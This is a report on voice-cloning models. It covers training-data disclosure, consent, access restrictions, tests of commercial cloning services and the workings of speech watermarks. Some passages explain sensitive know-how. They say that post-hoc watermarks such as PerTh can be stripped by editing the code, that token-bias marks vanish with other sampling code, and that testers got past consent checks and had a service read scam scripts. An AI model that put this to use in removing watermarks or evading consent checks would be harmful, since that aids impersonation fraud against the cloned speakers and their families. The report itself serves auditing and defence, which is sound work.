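A watermark claim can also be too vague to check. *HeartMuLa* (2026), a paper about a family of open-source music models, states that its developers "implement a watermarking model to ensure audio security and facilitate content authentication". The statement does not specify where the watermark enters the audio or who can detect it. One user publicly quoted the passage and advised others not to look for the watermark in the code, saying it was probably in the weights. The user also warned that streaming services would reject songs made with the model.

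The guess about the weights may be right, but the reasoning behind it is weak. If the developers use a post-hoc watermark, a separate program adds it to the finished audio, and the released code should contain a call to that program. The phrase "watermarking model" suggests this arrangement. The code will contain no such call if the watermark is built in, meaning the model's own weights produce it. But the call would also be missing if the developers watermark only what they generate on their own servers, or if they never finished the feature. Finding no call therefore rules out a post-hoc watermark in the public release, but an outsider would need the detector or a clear statement from the developers to choose among the other explanations. The worry about streaming services also depends on access to the detector, since a service needs it to find the watermark before it can reject a song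 for having one.

### What makers disclose about training data

The evidence for claims about training data is the collection of recordings, and makers differ widely in how much of it they show. *Raon-OpenTTS* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in releasing the whole collection, along with the filtering program, the training code and the weights. The team assembled 615,000 hours of English speech, filtered them down to 510,000, and trained models of 0.3 and 1 billion parameters. Most of the other figures below come from the paper's comparison of recent models.

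| Model | Hours of training speech | What outsiders can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Raon-OpenTTS | 510,000 | The full collection, with the source and licence of each part |
| T5Gemma-TTS | About 170,000 | The names of two public collections |
| F5-TTS | About 100,000 | The name of one public collection |
| VoxCPM (the predecessor of VoxCPM2) | 1.8 million | No data |
| Qwen3-TTS | About 5 million | No data |
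| Voxtral TTS | Not given | No data |

Even the names of the public collections used in training help outsiders check claims about a model's data and quality. In *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report*, Arata and Kurihara (2026) name Emilia, a large set of speech gathered from the internet, and LibriHeavy, about 50,000 hours of audiobooks. They put the English part of their training data at about 100,000 hours. Kim and colleagues count 47,000 English hours in Emilia, so the two collections add up to roughly that total. Arata and Kurihara also warn that LibriHeavy includes all of LibriSpeech, on which they tested the model's English. Because the model was trained on recordings from the test, they treat its English scores as an upper limit. Kim and colleagues avoided a similar overlap by leaving a collection called Common Voice, which a standard test draws on, out of their training data. Qwen3-TTS has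 the lowest error rate on that test, but nobody outside Alibaba can check whether its training data overlaps with the test, which makes the result weaker evidence of quality.

Publishing each dataset's licence also lets outsiders catch mistakes. Kim and colleagues list Emilia under a licence that allows commercial use and its sister collection, Emilia-YODAS, under one that doesn't. Arata and Kurihara, however, describe Emilia as licensed for non-commercial research. The two descriptions can hardly both be right for the same release, and Kim and colleagues appear to have swapped the two licences. With the licences as printed, about 16% of the hours in their collection are closed to commercial use. If they were swapped, the correct share is about 9%. A company that wants to build a product on this data needs to know which hours are affected, and it could not have spotted the problem from an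 hour count alone.

Someone who suspects that their voice is in the collection can, in principle, search for it. At the bit rate the team used, 615,000 hours take up about 18 terabytes, which is a lot for an individual but manageable for a university. The searcher would compute a speaker vector for each of the 240 million segments and look for close matches. A verification model with a false positive rate of 0.01%, the figure from the test of bank-style systems described earlier, would produce about 24,000 false matches. The searcher would then have to group the matches by recording and listen to the most likely ones, which is tedious. This search isn't possible for Qwen3-TTS or Voxtral TTS.

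Publishing data does not prove that a model was trained only on that data. The best check is to repeat the training and see whether the new model performs like the original. Training the larger Raon-OpenTTS model took the equivalent of about 9,000 hours on one high-end Nvidia chip, or roughly six days on 64 of them. A well-funded laboratory could afford that, though few would spend the money only to check someone else's paper.

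The results for Raon-OpenTTS weaken, at least for English, the common defence of secrecy that the best voices need data a company cannot share. The larger Raon-OpenTTS model was trained on about a tenth as much speech as Qwen3-TTS. On the standard test, it had a word error rate of 1.78%, against 1.46% for Qwen3-TTS, and the highest speaker similarity of any open-weight model in the comparison.

### Why a licence is not the speaker's consent

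YouTube videos under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence, make up 335,000 hours of the Raon-OpenTTS collection, which is more than half. A maker who uses such data can truthfully call it "openly licensed" even if the speakers never agreed. The right to license a recording usually belongs to whoever made it, and that person may not know the speakers. Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025), in *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, point out that US copyright law generally does not protect a voice as such.

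The YouTube recordings that Kim and colleagues used run from about 15 minutes to several hours. Software removes background music, works out who is speaking when, and cuts the audio into clips of 3 to 30 seconds, each with one main speaker. A panel guest's speech therefore becomes its own set of clips, although the channel's owner chose the licence. CC BY 4.0 expressly leaves out publicity and privacy rights, and where it waives such rights, it waives only those of the person granting the licence, not the guest's. The team filtered the clips by noise, transcript accuracy and the share of each clip that contains speech, none of which shows whether the speaker gave permission.

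People who publish recordings of their own voice may not have agreed to cloning. LibriSpeech and LibriHeavy derive from LibriVox, whose volunteers read books aloud and place the recordings in the public domain. Many did so to provide free audiobooks, years before anyone could copy a voice from a few seconds of sound, so it would be a stretch to treat their recordings as consent to cloning. Copyright does not restrict any future use of a public domain recording, but a voice also identifies a person to relatives and banks, and the volunteers cannot change it the way they could change a password.

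Contracts do not always help. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 20 professional voice actors, who described losing track of their recordings after delivering them. One actor's agent asked a television client to confirm that it would not use the recordings for AI. The client refused, and they turned the job down. Another actor found that a client had used an audition recording in the finished product, though the client later booked the actor. Twenty interviews cannot show how common such cases are, but they do show that people who sell their voices for a living, some of them with agents, have trouble controlling what happens to a recording, and a guest in a YouTube video has much less control.

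"We have consent" can also mean consent from the people whose recordings trained the model, or from the person whose clip a user supplies to clone a voice. With zero-shot cloning, these groups need not overlap. A model could imitate the daughter of the Arizona mother who received the ransom call even if the daughter's voice was not in any training set. Signed forms from every speaker in the training data would still matter a great deal to those speakers, but they would not make impersonation, including family fraud, any harder.

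To check a claim that the training speakers agreed, someone has to read the consent form, see whether it mentions synthetic speech, and match the signed forms to the recordings. The forms contain names and signatures, so a maker has good reasons not to publish them, but it could let an independent auditor inspect a random sample. If the auditor drew 300 speakers and found a valid form for each, the auditor could estimate, using the 3/n rule, that less than about 1% of all the speakers lack one.

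### What the weights reveal about the data

When a maker publishes weights and no data, an outsider can still look for traces of particular recordings. Training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts its training recordings well, so those recordings tend to be slightly less surprising to the finished model than similar ones it never encountered. For a model that predicts speech codes, the surprise of a recording with codes c₁ to c_T is

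−(1/T) × Σ log p(c_t | c₁, …, c_{t−1}, text),

the average, over all steps, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the code that actually came next. The method is known as membership inference.

Suppose a narrator published 200 recordings before a model was trained and 200 after. If the model predicts the older ones clearly better, its maker may have trained on them. But the older recordings might be easier for any model to predict, perhaps because she later bought a new microphone. She can control for this by repeating the measurement on a model whose training data is public and does not include her recordings. If the gap appears only in the suspect model, her case is much stronger. Finding no gap would not show that the maker left her recordings out, because a model trained on them once among millions of hours of audio may keep no measurable trace of them.

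A good zero-shot model should be able to imitate the narrator from a clip of her speech whether or not it was trained on her recordings, so a convincing clone doesn't show that it was. Producing her voice without any clip would be far more telling.

The test also needs the encoder, which turns a recording into codes that the model can assign probabilities to. Mistral left the encoder out of the Voxtral TTS download. Microsoft removed the corresponding part of VibeVoice-Realtime to stop users from making their own voice representations, according to the model's card. These omissions may limit cloning, but they also make it much harder for a narrator to find out whether her recordings were used to train the model. A maker could withhold the encoder and still let people check by running the test itself on recordings they submit, though they would have to trust the maker's result.

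No test of the weights can show whether a speaker consented to the use of a recording, because training on the recording has the same effect on the model either way.

### Whether open weights make a model auditable

Defenders of open models often argue that openness is itself a safeguard, because anyone can examine the model. This argument is strong for questions about behaviour. Testers don't need permission, and others can later repeat their tests on the same file, whereas the provider of a hosted model can change it between tests. Kim and colleagues ran the official weights of the open models in their comparison, but for the closed models they had to reprint the makers' published figures.

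In tests by Kim and colleagues, Qwen3-TTS had a word error rate of 79% when the reference clips came from recordings of real meetings, although it had made the fewest word errors of any model on the standard test. The rate was 44% for VoxCPM and 5.6% for the larger Raon-OpenTTS model. These results matter to anyone planning to clone voices from ordinary conversation. They should be read with caution, because Kim and colleagues designed the test and their own model came first. But the meeting recordings and the weights are public, so Alibaba or anyone else can repeat the measurement and dispute it. This is a working example of the kind of audit that the defenders have in mind.

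The argument holds for a model's behaviour but not for training data or consent, which the weights do not record. Formal assessments of openness, such as *MusGO* (2025), a framework for music-generating models, cannot supply that information. They can show how much a maker has released, and so where to look for evidence, but a very open release can still come with a false claim about a watermark.

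Makers can also discourage outsiders from auditing what they are able to test. In the VibeVoice-Realtime model card, Microsoft prohibits interfering with the watermark, as well as reverse engineering or modification "for purposes beyond the intended scope of use". The intended scope is research, so studying the watermark is probably allowed. But the obvious way to find a watermarking step is to switch it off and compare the results, and a cautious university lawyer might object. The card also states that the model is under the MIT licence, which permits modification without such conditions. A maker who wants outsiders to check its safeguards could exempt good-faith testing from the prohibition.

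Weights are least informative about how other people use a model. The pages for two of the VibeVoice copies show 13 and 3 downloads in the previous month, but one download can produce any number of recordings, and people can share copies in ways that no website counts. Microsoft withdrew the code eleven days after the release without describing the misuses, so outsiders cannot tell whether the people who misused the model had removed the disclaimer and watermark or whether the released model had never included them.

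## Judging limits on who can clone a voice

Microsoft tried to restrict VibeVoice after publishing it. Other makers set their limits beforehand and cite them as safeguards, but "restricted access" can mean anything from a model no outsider has ever run to one restricted only by a sentence in its licence file. The table lists the limits roughly from strongest to weakest, though a well-built consent check can stop more people than a careless review of applicants.

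| Limit | What it can prevent | Who bears the burden | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | All outside use of that model | Everyone with a legitimate use for it | Search for products, downloads and leaked copies |
| Hosted access only | Cloning that leaves no record with the provider | People who need privacy, or a voice that outlasts the provider | Open an ordinary account and see what it permits |
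| Weights without the cloning component | Cloning new voices with the files as published | Patients and others who want to clone their own voice offline | Run the model with a new reference clip |
| Weights after manual review | Downloads by anonymous strangers | Applicants without an institution | Try to download without approval, and ask how many applicants the maker has refused |
| Proof of consent | Cloning without the speaker's cooperation | People who can no longer speak | Try to clone a colleague who has agreed to the test but takes no part in the consent check |
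| Licence terms | Open commercial use by law-abiding companies | Small businesses | Read the licence and look for cases of enforcement |

### Models that stay with their maker

OpenAI did not release Voice Engine at first, then gave limited hosted access to it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company developed the model in late 2022, and it could copy a voice from a 15-second recording and its transcript. At first, the public heard only voices that OpenAI had chosen, in ChatGPT's voice mode in September 2023 and then as six preset voices for developers that November. In March 2024, OpenAI let a small group of partners create custom voices. The partners had to get the speaker's explicit approval and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated.

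By then, other cloning tools were easy to get. ElevenLabs had offered cloning for over a year. VoiceCraft, an open model from the University of Texas at Austin and the company Rembrand, came out eight days before OpenAI announced Voice Engine and needed only three seconds of speech, according to The Decoder's *Open-source voice cloning model "Voice Craft" steamrolls over OpenAI's ethical concerns*. Withholding Voice Engine prevented misuse of that model but probably did little to limit what fraudsters could do. It also gave OpenAI time to brief policymakers and argue that banks should stop relying on voice authentication, but the delay was useful only if banks acted on the warning.

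In autumn 2026, OpenAI still restricted who could clone a voice. Its developer documentation limits cloning from recordings to "eligible customers", who apply through the sales team and can create at most 20 such voices per organisation. Any developer can create a voice from a written description, which requires no recording of a real person. Google appears less selective. *Google's new Gemini TTS models can clone a voice from 30 seconds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google began rolling out Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS to developers on 23 September 2026, and that the model clones a voice from a 30-second sample once the user has supplied a consent recording.

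### Weights without the cloning component

A maker can also publish a model but leave out the part that takes in new voices. In Voxtral TTS, cloning amounts to

output = D(G(E(clip), text)),

where E is the encoder, G is the pair of networks that predicts the new codes, and D is the decoder. The public download contains G, D and 20 preset voices that Mistral has already processed. Users can make any of the 20 say whatever they like, but they have no E to turn a new clip into codes, and D works only in the other direction.

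This limit is easy to test. vLLM is a program for running models, and its guide *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603* warns that a request with a reference clip fails with an error about missing encoder weights. Mistral AI's model card, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, directs anyone who wants a custom voice to the company's hosted AI Studio. But the card also advertises "easy adaptation to new voices", which a reader could mistake for a feature of the downloadable model.

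The French research lab Kyutai has changed its position on voice cloning, so its 2025 statement no longer describes its general policy. In July 2025, Kyutai released a model that takes its voice from a 10-second sample, but it withheld direct cloning "to prevent abuse". Users could choose from hundreds of ready-made voices taken from public speech collections, and could donate their own if they wanted more. In January 2026, the lab introduced a much smaller model that runs on an ordinary laptop processor. Kyutai's *Pocket TTS* lists voice cloning among the model's features, though the lab also offers a version without it. Kyutai's *Text-To-Speech* collection page showed about 32,600 recent downloads of the version with cloning and 35,800 of the version without.

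VibeVoice-Realtime, which Microsoft released in December 2025, comes with fixed voices stored as embeddings, the numbers that the model computes from a speaker's recording. Microsoft (2025) said it chose this format to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to let the model start speaking sooner. Users who want another voice have to contact the team. In Pocket TTS, according to *phoonnx pocket tts*, a voice is stored as the internal state of the network after it has processed the speaker's audio. In both cases, the user receives the result of a computation but needs the missing component that performs it to clone someone else's voice.

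Withholding a component has generally delayed cloning by outsiders more than prevented it, so a claim that a published model "cannot clone" should include a date. The limit also addresses only some misuse. A preset voice is useless for impersonating someone's daughter or passing a bank's voice check, but it can read a fake tax demand as well as a clone can.

### Weights for approved users

Developers call model weights "gated" both when staff review each applicant before releasing them and when anyone can download them after accepting terms, but only the staff review limits who gets the model.

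Genpio reviews requests for its multilingual voice-cloning model by hand. It accepts people and organisations whose profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows who they are and what they want to build, and it declines anonymous requests. The model's page showed four downloads in a month. Users of the voice-cloning version of Pocket TTS only have to accept the model's terms, according to Talemate's *Pocket TTS*, a setup guide for a program that uses the model. The licence from Kyutai, which developed Pocket TTS, also permits redistribution, and others have posted copies that users can download without accepting the terms.

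Genpio can revoke its approval, but this only stops future downloads. The review also relies on profiles that applicants write themselves, and a plausible profile may be little evidence of what they will do with the weights. An honest student or freelance journalist may have no affiliation to show. A maker could help outsiders judge its review by publishing its criteria, the number of applications and refusals, and what it does when an approved user breaks the rules.

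### Forms of consent

A consent check is reliable only on a hosted service, because people who run a model on their own computer can skip it. Services use several kinds of evidence of consent, often together.

The weakest limit is a checkbox that the user ticks to declare that the speaker has agreed. The speaker isn't involved. If the declaration turns out to be false, the provider has grounds to close the account, but by then the clone already exists.

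A recorded phrase is better evidence because someone has to say the words. OpenAI provides a fixed phrase in each of 16 languages and rejects recordings that depart from it. The phrase names only OpenAI, so the recording doesn't show that the speaker knew which customer would use the clone. Microsoft's hosted cloning service asks speakers to give their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice.

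A speaker match compares the voice in the consent recording with the voice in the reference clip. Without this comparison, the consent phrase doesn't show that the person who consented is the person being cloned. OpenAI requires the two voices to match, and Google says that Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS checks this before it creates a voice. Constantin's article gives no error rates for Google's check, including how often it accepts the wrong speaker.

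PatientDesk AI, which sells a Turkish voice service, has published more detail about its own check. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of clone. An instant clone needs a clip of 3 to 30 seconds, while a "professional" clone fine-tunes the model on one to five minutes of speech. For a professional clone, the speaker must read a sentence aloud in the browser. The service picks the sentence at random from about three million and accepts it for only 15 minutes, so an old recording of the speaker is very unlikely to contain it. A speech recogniser checks the words, and the service then compares the voice with the uploaded recordings.

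The team tested the speaker match on recordings of 13 people. They report that it rejects 0.5% of genuine readings and accepts 0.45% of readings by someone else. The second figure corresponds to 11 errors in 2,460 comparisons. The first cannot be a simple count, because there were only 84 comparisons of a speaker with themselves, and a single error would be 1.2%. Even with no errors in those 84, the true rate could be as high as about 3.6% by the 3/n rule. The impostors in this test were real people, so the results don't show how often the system would accept a clone. The speaker verification model in the earlier bank-style test accepted clones at high rates.

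Saygili and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their own system. Instant clones have no live check, so the only safeguard against misuse is the user's statement. Their average speaker similarity is 0.66, not much below the 0.77 of professional clones, which do have the check. The company doesn't yet watermark its audio, and its only policy on public figures is to require consent. It plans to add watermarks and to extend the live check to instant clones. The claim that "Alania-2 verifies consent with a live reading" is currently true of only one of the company's two cloning products.

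Requiring a live reading also excludes some of the people with the best reasons to clone a voice. Someone who has lost their speech to motor neurone disease may have hours of old recordings but cannot read a new sentence aloud. A provider can make exceptions, but its staff then have to judge each case. Anyone assessing the service should ask what proof the staff accept, because a lax exception would weaken the check for everyone.

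### What outside tests found

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined six commercial cloning services for a report published in March 2025. Brookman (2025) describes the design in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The researchers chose services that were free or cheap and that differed in their safeguards, then tried to clone an employee's voice on each from publicly available audio. They easily made clones on ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which asked only for a ticked box or a similar statement. Descript and Resemble AI required the user to speak a specific phrase.

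News reports gave different counts for the same test. The figure of four covers only the services with no technical check. NBC Miami reported that five of the six services had safeguards that were easy to get past, because it included Resemble AI, whose check the researchers had defeated without much trouble. NBC Miami called Descript's check "somewhat effective". IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) noted that neither company's check was infallible.

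Identity checks were no stricter, as four of the services required only a name, an email address or both. ElevenLabs charged $5 for a custom clone and Resemble AI charged $1, while the others were free. Consumer Reports recommended that companies collect credit card details, which would help investigators trace a fraudulent clone to a customer.

A sample of six services, chosen to cover a range of practices, can't show what share of the market lacks safeguards. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds that some companies did not answer the researchers' questions, and that those that did were describing their own practices. The attempts at cloning are stronger evidence, because one unauthorised clone is enough to refute a claim that a service clones voices only with the speaker's consent.

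Such results need a date because services can change their safeguards. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), addressed to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, describes a later test of Speechify. Law students from the University of California, Los Angeles, opened free and paid accounts and tried to clone the voices of a private person and a public figure who had not licensed their voice. By July 2026, Speechify also asked users to read a script, a step that Consumer Reports had not found the year before. According to the complaint, neither the script nor the tick box stopped the testers. They also got the service to read out several known scam messages, including a grandchild's plea for bail money, and to repeat the message of the New Hampshire robocall in a clone of Joe Biden's voice.

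The complaint is an advocacy document that asks regulators to act, so it presents one side. Speechify or anyone else can easily check its main finding, though. The complaint also records that Consumer Reports could clone a voice on Speechify for free in 2025, but by mid-2026 the free plan excluded cloning, and the cheapest plan that offered it cost $19 a month. This change may have made misuse slightly harder because a payment usually leaves a record, although the complaint says that users could get around some of the paywalls.

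In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and the video company VEED what they could do to prevent scams, according to MLex's *US senator writes to AI voice-cloning companies about concerns over scams* (2026). Any written answers would be useful mainly as a list of claims to test.

### Licence terms

A licence can forbid impersonation, but nothing in a downloaded model enforces that ban. A licence is unlikely to deter someone planning to defraud a family. It mostly affects people with a business to protect, whom the maker can find and sue.

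A strict licence may have little to do with safety. Mistral AI says it bans commercial use of Voxtral because the preset voices come from speech collections with non-commercial licences, and the model inherits their terms. A ban on commercial use would also miss a lot of harm. The athletic director who faked a recording of his principal, for example, wasn't selling anything. In its model card, Mistral separately forbids uses that violate other people's rights, which comes closer to covering his case. Genpio explicitly prohibits cloning people without their permission.

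Someone checking a claim that a licence "prohibits misuse" should read the licence file as well as the model card, since the two may differ. They should also look for a case where the maker acted on a violation. If they find none, the prohibition may still influence honest users, but they have no evidence that it restrains anyone else.

### Withdrawing a model after release

A permissive licence also limits what makers can do if they change their minds. Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute the software. On 5 September it disabled the project's GitHub repository because people had used the model in ways that did not fit its stated purpose. In the original notice, preserved in a copy of the project page from that December, Microsoft described this as temporary. It later reopened the repository without the text-to-speech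 code and used it for other speech models. In the news entry for 5 September, Microsoft now says it removed that code.

Despite the withdrawal, Microsoft's Hugging Face page still listed the weights of VibeVoice-1.5B in July 2026, with about 35,100 recent downloads. Other people had also kept the code. One copy, *ViPodspeak* by brenth82, is a community-maintained version meant to preserve it, with unofficial fine-tuning tools that Microsoft had not included. The MIT licence has no clause that would let Microsoft revoke permission for such copies.

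Microsoft closed its online demo and stopped distributing the code, so a casual user had to look harder for a working version. It also made clear that it no longer supported this use of the model. But it had no control over existing copies, and the people maintaining them could keep adding features. Withdrawal is most effective in the first hours after a release, before many people have downloaded the files, and eleven days was much too late. Anyone who hears that a maker has "withdrawn" a voice model should look separately for the code, the weights, the demo and third-party copies.

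### The case for open release

Many researchers think cloning models should be public despite these risks. The VoiceCraft team, quoted by The Decoder, argue that open release can "catalyze the development of more robust countermeasures", because many people can look for weaknesses and try remedies. This argument has some merit, since researchers who have the weights don't need a provider's permission and can generate clones with settings that a hosted service might not offer.

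Critics can reply that defenders don't need everyone to have the model. Someone training a detector mainly needs examples of synthetic speech, which a maker can publish without the weights. Saygili and colleagues, for instance, kept the Alania-2 weights private but released 3,411 hours of synthetic Turkish speech in invented voices. VoxCPM2 generated that speech, so it would be more useful for detecting VoxCPM2 than Alania-2, but a maker could release speech generated by its own model. Researchers who need to modify a model could get the weights through a manual review.

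Each alternative has a drawback. Researchers can't tell from a fixed set of recordings what happens when someone changes the settings or retrains the model, and a maker that reviews applicants can turn away its critics. But timing is a reason to limit access at first, at least for a model that can do something new. A fraudster can use it on the day of its release, while a detector or a bank's new procedure may take months to develop. If the maker gives researchers access first and publishes the model later, defenders get a head start and the public still gets the model. Waiting helps less when the model only matches what anyone can already download, and researchers also have less to learn from it.

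Makers who justify a release by its value to defenders should be able to point to results, such as a detector that researchers trained on the model's output or a weakness that outsiders found and the maker fixed. The VoiceCraft team said they were working on watermarking and detection, and anyone can check that claim against what they have published since.

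## How speech watermarks work and how to check that one is present

Limits on access are much less effective once someone else has a copy of the model. A watermark is meant to help even then, because it stays in the audio and lets whoever receives a clip check for it. A claim that a model's output is watermarked is also easier to test than most safety claims, since an outsider with the right detection program can do it on a computer in an afternoon. What the test proves depends on where the watermark is added. A separate program can add it to the finished waveform, the software that selects the model's speech codes can favour some codes over others, or the maker can train the model so that its weights produce the watermark.

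### Adding a watermark to finished audio

San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, introduced AudioSeal, the starting point for much of the later work on speech watermarks. It consists of two neural networks trained together. The generator takes in a waveform s and puts out a second, very faint waveform δ of the same length, and the program adds the two:

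s_w = s + δ.

The generator does not produce speech. The detector takes any waveform and estimates the probability that the watermark is present in each sample, at 16,000 samples per second.

The training has to make the watermark easy to detect and hard to hear. For detection, the team used a localisation loss,

L = −(1/T) × Σ [y_t log D_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − D_t)],

where D_t is the detector's estimate for sample t, and y_t is 1 if that sample is marked and 0 if it is not. To give the detector something to locate, the team picked five stretches of a tenth of a second in each one-second training clip. They put back the original audio with probability 0.4, inserted silence or someone else's speech with probability 0.2 each, and otherwise left the stretch alone. The detector therefore learned from unmarked audio as well. Developers of earlier neural watermarks had usually trained a decoder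 only on marked audio, so nothing in the training controlled how it behaved on an ordinary recording.

The main perceptual loss relies on auditory masking: people don't notice a quiet sound when a louder one occurs at the same time and in the same frequency range. The team divided the speech and the watermark into frequency bands and short time windows. For each combination of band b and window w, they computed how loud the watermark was relative to the speech,

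l(b, w) = loudness of δ − loudness of s,

and minimised Σ softmax(l) × l. The softmax puts most of the weight on the places where the watermark stands out most, so the training doesn't waste effort on places where nobody could hear it anyway. The resulting watermark follows the shape of the speech. In a listening test, marked clips averaged 77 out of 100 for quality, against 80 for the originals.

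An AudioSeal watermark can also carry a 16-bit payload that identifies, for example, the model version. The detector has one output for each bit and another that indicates whether the watermark is present. This last output is averaged over the clip and compared with a threshold, normally 0.5. Because the detector works sample by sample, it can also locate a single synthetic sentence in a longer recording. San Roman and colleagues measured the overlap between the marked stretch and the stretch the detector picked out, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one marked second in a ten-second clip, their main text gives 0.99, but an appendix table gives 0.80 for what it describes as the same setting. Anyone who plans to rely on the exact boundaries should repeat the measurement.

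Open voice models use two other post-hoc watermarks, PerTh and SilentCipher. PerTh, short for "perceptual threshold", is a neural watermark from the voice company Resemble AI. According to Resemble AI's *PerTh Watermarker*, it places data in frequency regions that louder nearby sounds mask. SilentCipher, from Sony, uses a model of human hearing to limit the watermark's strength directly, instead of relying on a perceptual loss. Its payload is five numbers from 0 to 255, or 40 bits. Sony's *SilentCipher* provides public models for audio at 44,100 and 16,000 samples a second, with functions for adding and detecting the watermark.

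### Biasing the choice of speech tokens

Many voice models generate speech as a sequence of codes, or tokens, and a watermark can tilt the choice of each one. Milis, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Tokens*, adapt a method that researchers first used for text. Before each choice, the program uses the previous h tokens to divide the vocabulary, in a way that looks random, into a "green" share γ and a "red" remainder. It then slightly raises the score of every green token. To check a recording of N tokens, the detector repeats the division at each step, counts the green tokens G, and computes

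z = (G − γN) / √(γ(1 − γ)N).

For unmarked audio, z should be near zero. A high value means that the recording has more green tokens than chance would explain.

Unlike a text detector, which has the tokens the model generated, a speech detector has only a waveform, which the codec's encoder has to turn back into tokens. The encoder computes continuous features from the sound and rounds each one to the nearest entry in a fixed list. Decoding and re-encoding shift the features a little, so a feature near the border between two entries can be rounded to a different entry. Wu, Milis and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Distortion-Free Watermark for Autoregressive Audio Generation Models*, found that 36% to 43% of the tokens changed in this way for SpiritLM, an open model that handles both speech and text, even though the audio had not been edited or sent over a phone line.

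A changed token can do damage twice, because it may switch from green to red and it also alters the division for the tokens that follow. If r is the share of tokens that survive re-encoding, and g is the share of green tokens that the model originally produced, the expected score is

z = √N × (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)) × r^(h+1).

Grouping similar tokens into clusters raises r. The encoder tends to confuse a token with a few similar ones, so the program can put these in one cluster and give the whole cluster the same colour, green or red. A token that changes into another member of its cluster then keeps its colour. Wu and colleagues sorted SpiritLM's speech tokens into 20 clusters by the similarity of their features, which cut the mismatch to between 21% and 23%. Milis and colleagues instead passed recordings through the codec twice, counted which tokens it mixed up, and formed the clusters with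 an algorithm that finds communities in networks. Their method doesn't need access to the codec's internals.

The score z depends heavily on how many tokens survive. Suppose a ten-second clip has 25 tokens a second, half the vocabulary is green, the model picks green 70% of the time, and the division depends on one previous token. If every token survived, z would be 6.3. If 62% survived, as in one of Wu and colleagues' tests before clustering, z would be 2.5, which about one in 150 unmarked clips would reach. If 79% survived, as in the same test after clustering, z would be 3.9, which about one in 25,000 unmarked clips would reach.

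In Wu and colleagues' own watermark, a secret key and the previous token determine which of the 20 clusters the program should favour. The model's probabilities stay the same when averaged over all keys. The detector counts how often a token comes from the expected cluster. In 250 tokens, chance would produce 12 or 13 matches. To keep the false positive rate below 1%, the detector flags only clips with at least 37. It found 88% to 97% of marked SpiritLM clips at that rate, depending on the test set, and 77% to 84% when the limit was 0.1%.

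Milis and colleagues, from the same University of Maryland group, report much stronger results for their version. They tested CosyVoice3, an open text-to-speech model. With plain token bias, the median marked clip would not have passed a 1% threshold. With clustering, the probability of the median clip's score arising by chance was about 5 in 100 trillion. Neither watermark carries a payload, so a check can show only whether the mark is present.

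A token bias is part of the code that samples from the model, so the published weights do not contain it. A user who runs those weights with other sampling code gets unmarked speech. If the maker publishes the watermarking code, it has to publish the key too.

*SSTMark* (Chu, Chen and Lu, 2026) marks the wording of generated speech. Its program transcribes the speech, replaces some words with synonyms that a keyed rule favours, and has a text-to-speech model read the new text. The detector needs only a good transcript. But the program changes what the speaker says, which would be unacceptable for a script that someone has approved word for word.

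### Training the watermark into the model

A watermark that outsiders can't skip has to be built into the model's weights. *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models* (San Roman, Fernandez, Deleforge and others, 2024) does this by marking the training data. A model trained on marked audio needs no separate watermarking step, because it generates internal codes whose decoded sound triggers the detector, whichever decoder the user chooses. The team proposes the method for open models and for identifying fine-tuned versions whose developers ignore the licence.

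A more recent system, THRIVE, puts a 16-bit payload into speech from two open models, Qwen3-TTS and Dots.tts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction*, leave the original weights unchanged and train small modules that work alongside them. Some modules add a pattern that depends on the payload to the model's internal states. Others change selected layers from W(h) to

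W(h) + (α/r) × B[m ⊙ A(h)],

where h is the layer's input, A and B are small trained matrices, r is their rank, α is a fixed scale, and m is a list of numbers computed from the payload. Two networks then try to read the payload, one from the waveform and one from a spectrogram, and a selector decides bit by bit which to trust. On unedited audio, the system recovered 99.9% of the bits from both models. The watermark may have a cost in quality, however. For Qwen3-TTS, an automatic naturalness score was 2.8 out of 5 with the full system and 3.3 with only the changed layers.

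Liu and colleagues designed this "generative" watermark for a hosted service, where an attacker receives only the finished speech. Its modules are separate from the Qwen3-TTS weights that Alibaba already publishes, so anyone with a local copy could run the model without them. The design does suggest a way to build a watermark into the weights. If the maker fixes the payload, m no longer changes, and the term B[m ⊙ A(h)] becomes an ordinary matrix that the maker can add to W. The changed layers alone were enough to recover 99.9% of the bits from unedited audio. Liu and colleagues didn't test releasing a model this way, and a user could still try to train the watermark out of the weights.

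### Who can leave the watermark out

These designs are easy to confuse. Resemble AI advertises "built-in watermarking" on every output of *Chatterbox Turbo*, its open voice-cloning model, but the watermark, PerTh, is post-hoc. Chatterbox generates a waveform, and its code passes the result to a separate library, *resemble-perth*, which adds the watermark before the audio is returned to the user. The library has one command that adds the watermark to any audio file and another that extracts it. The watermarking is built into the software package, but not into the model's weights, which generate audio without a watermark.

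Whoever runs the code therefore controls the watermark. A developer who installs the package and changes nothing gets marked audio, but the MIT licence lets users remove the watermarking step. A programmer who rewrites Chatterbox for another system has to port PerTh too. Some do, such as SceneWorks, whose *perth implicit* is an unofficial conversion of PerTh's weights for use in a Rust program.

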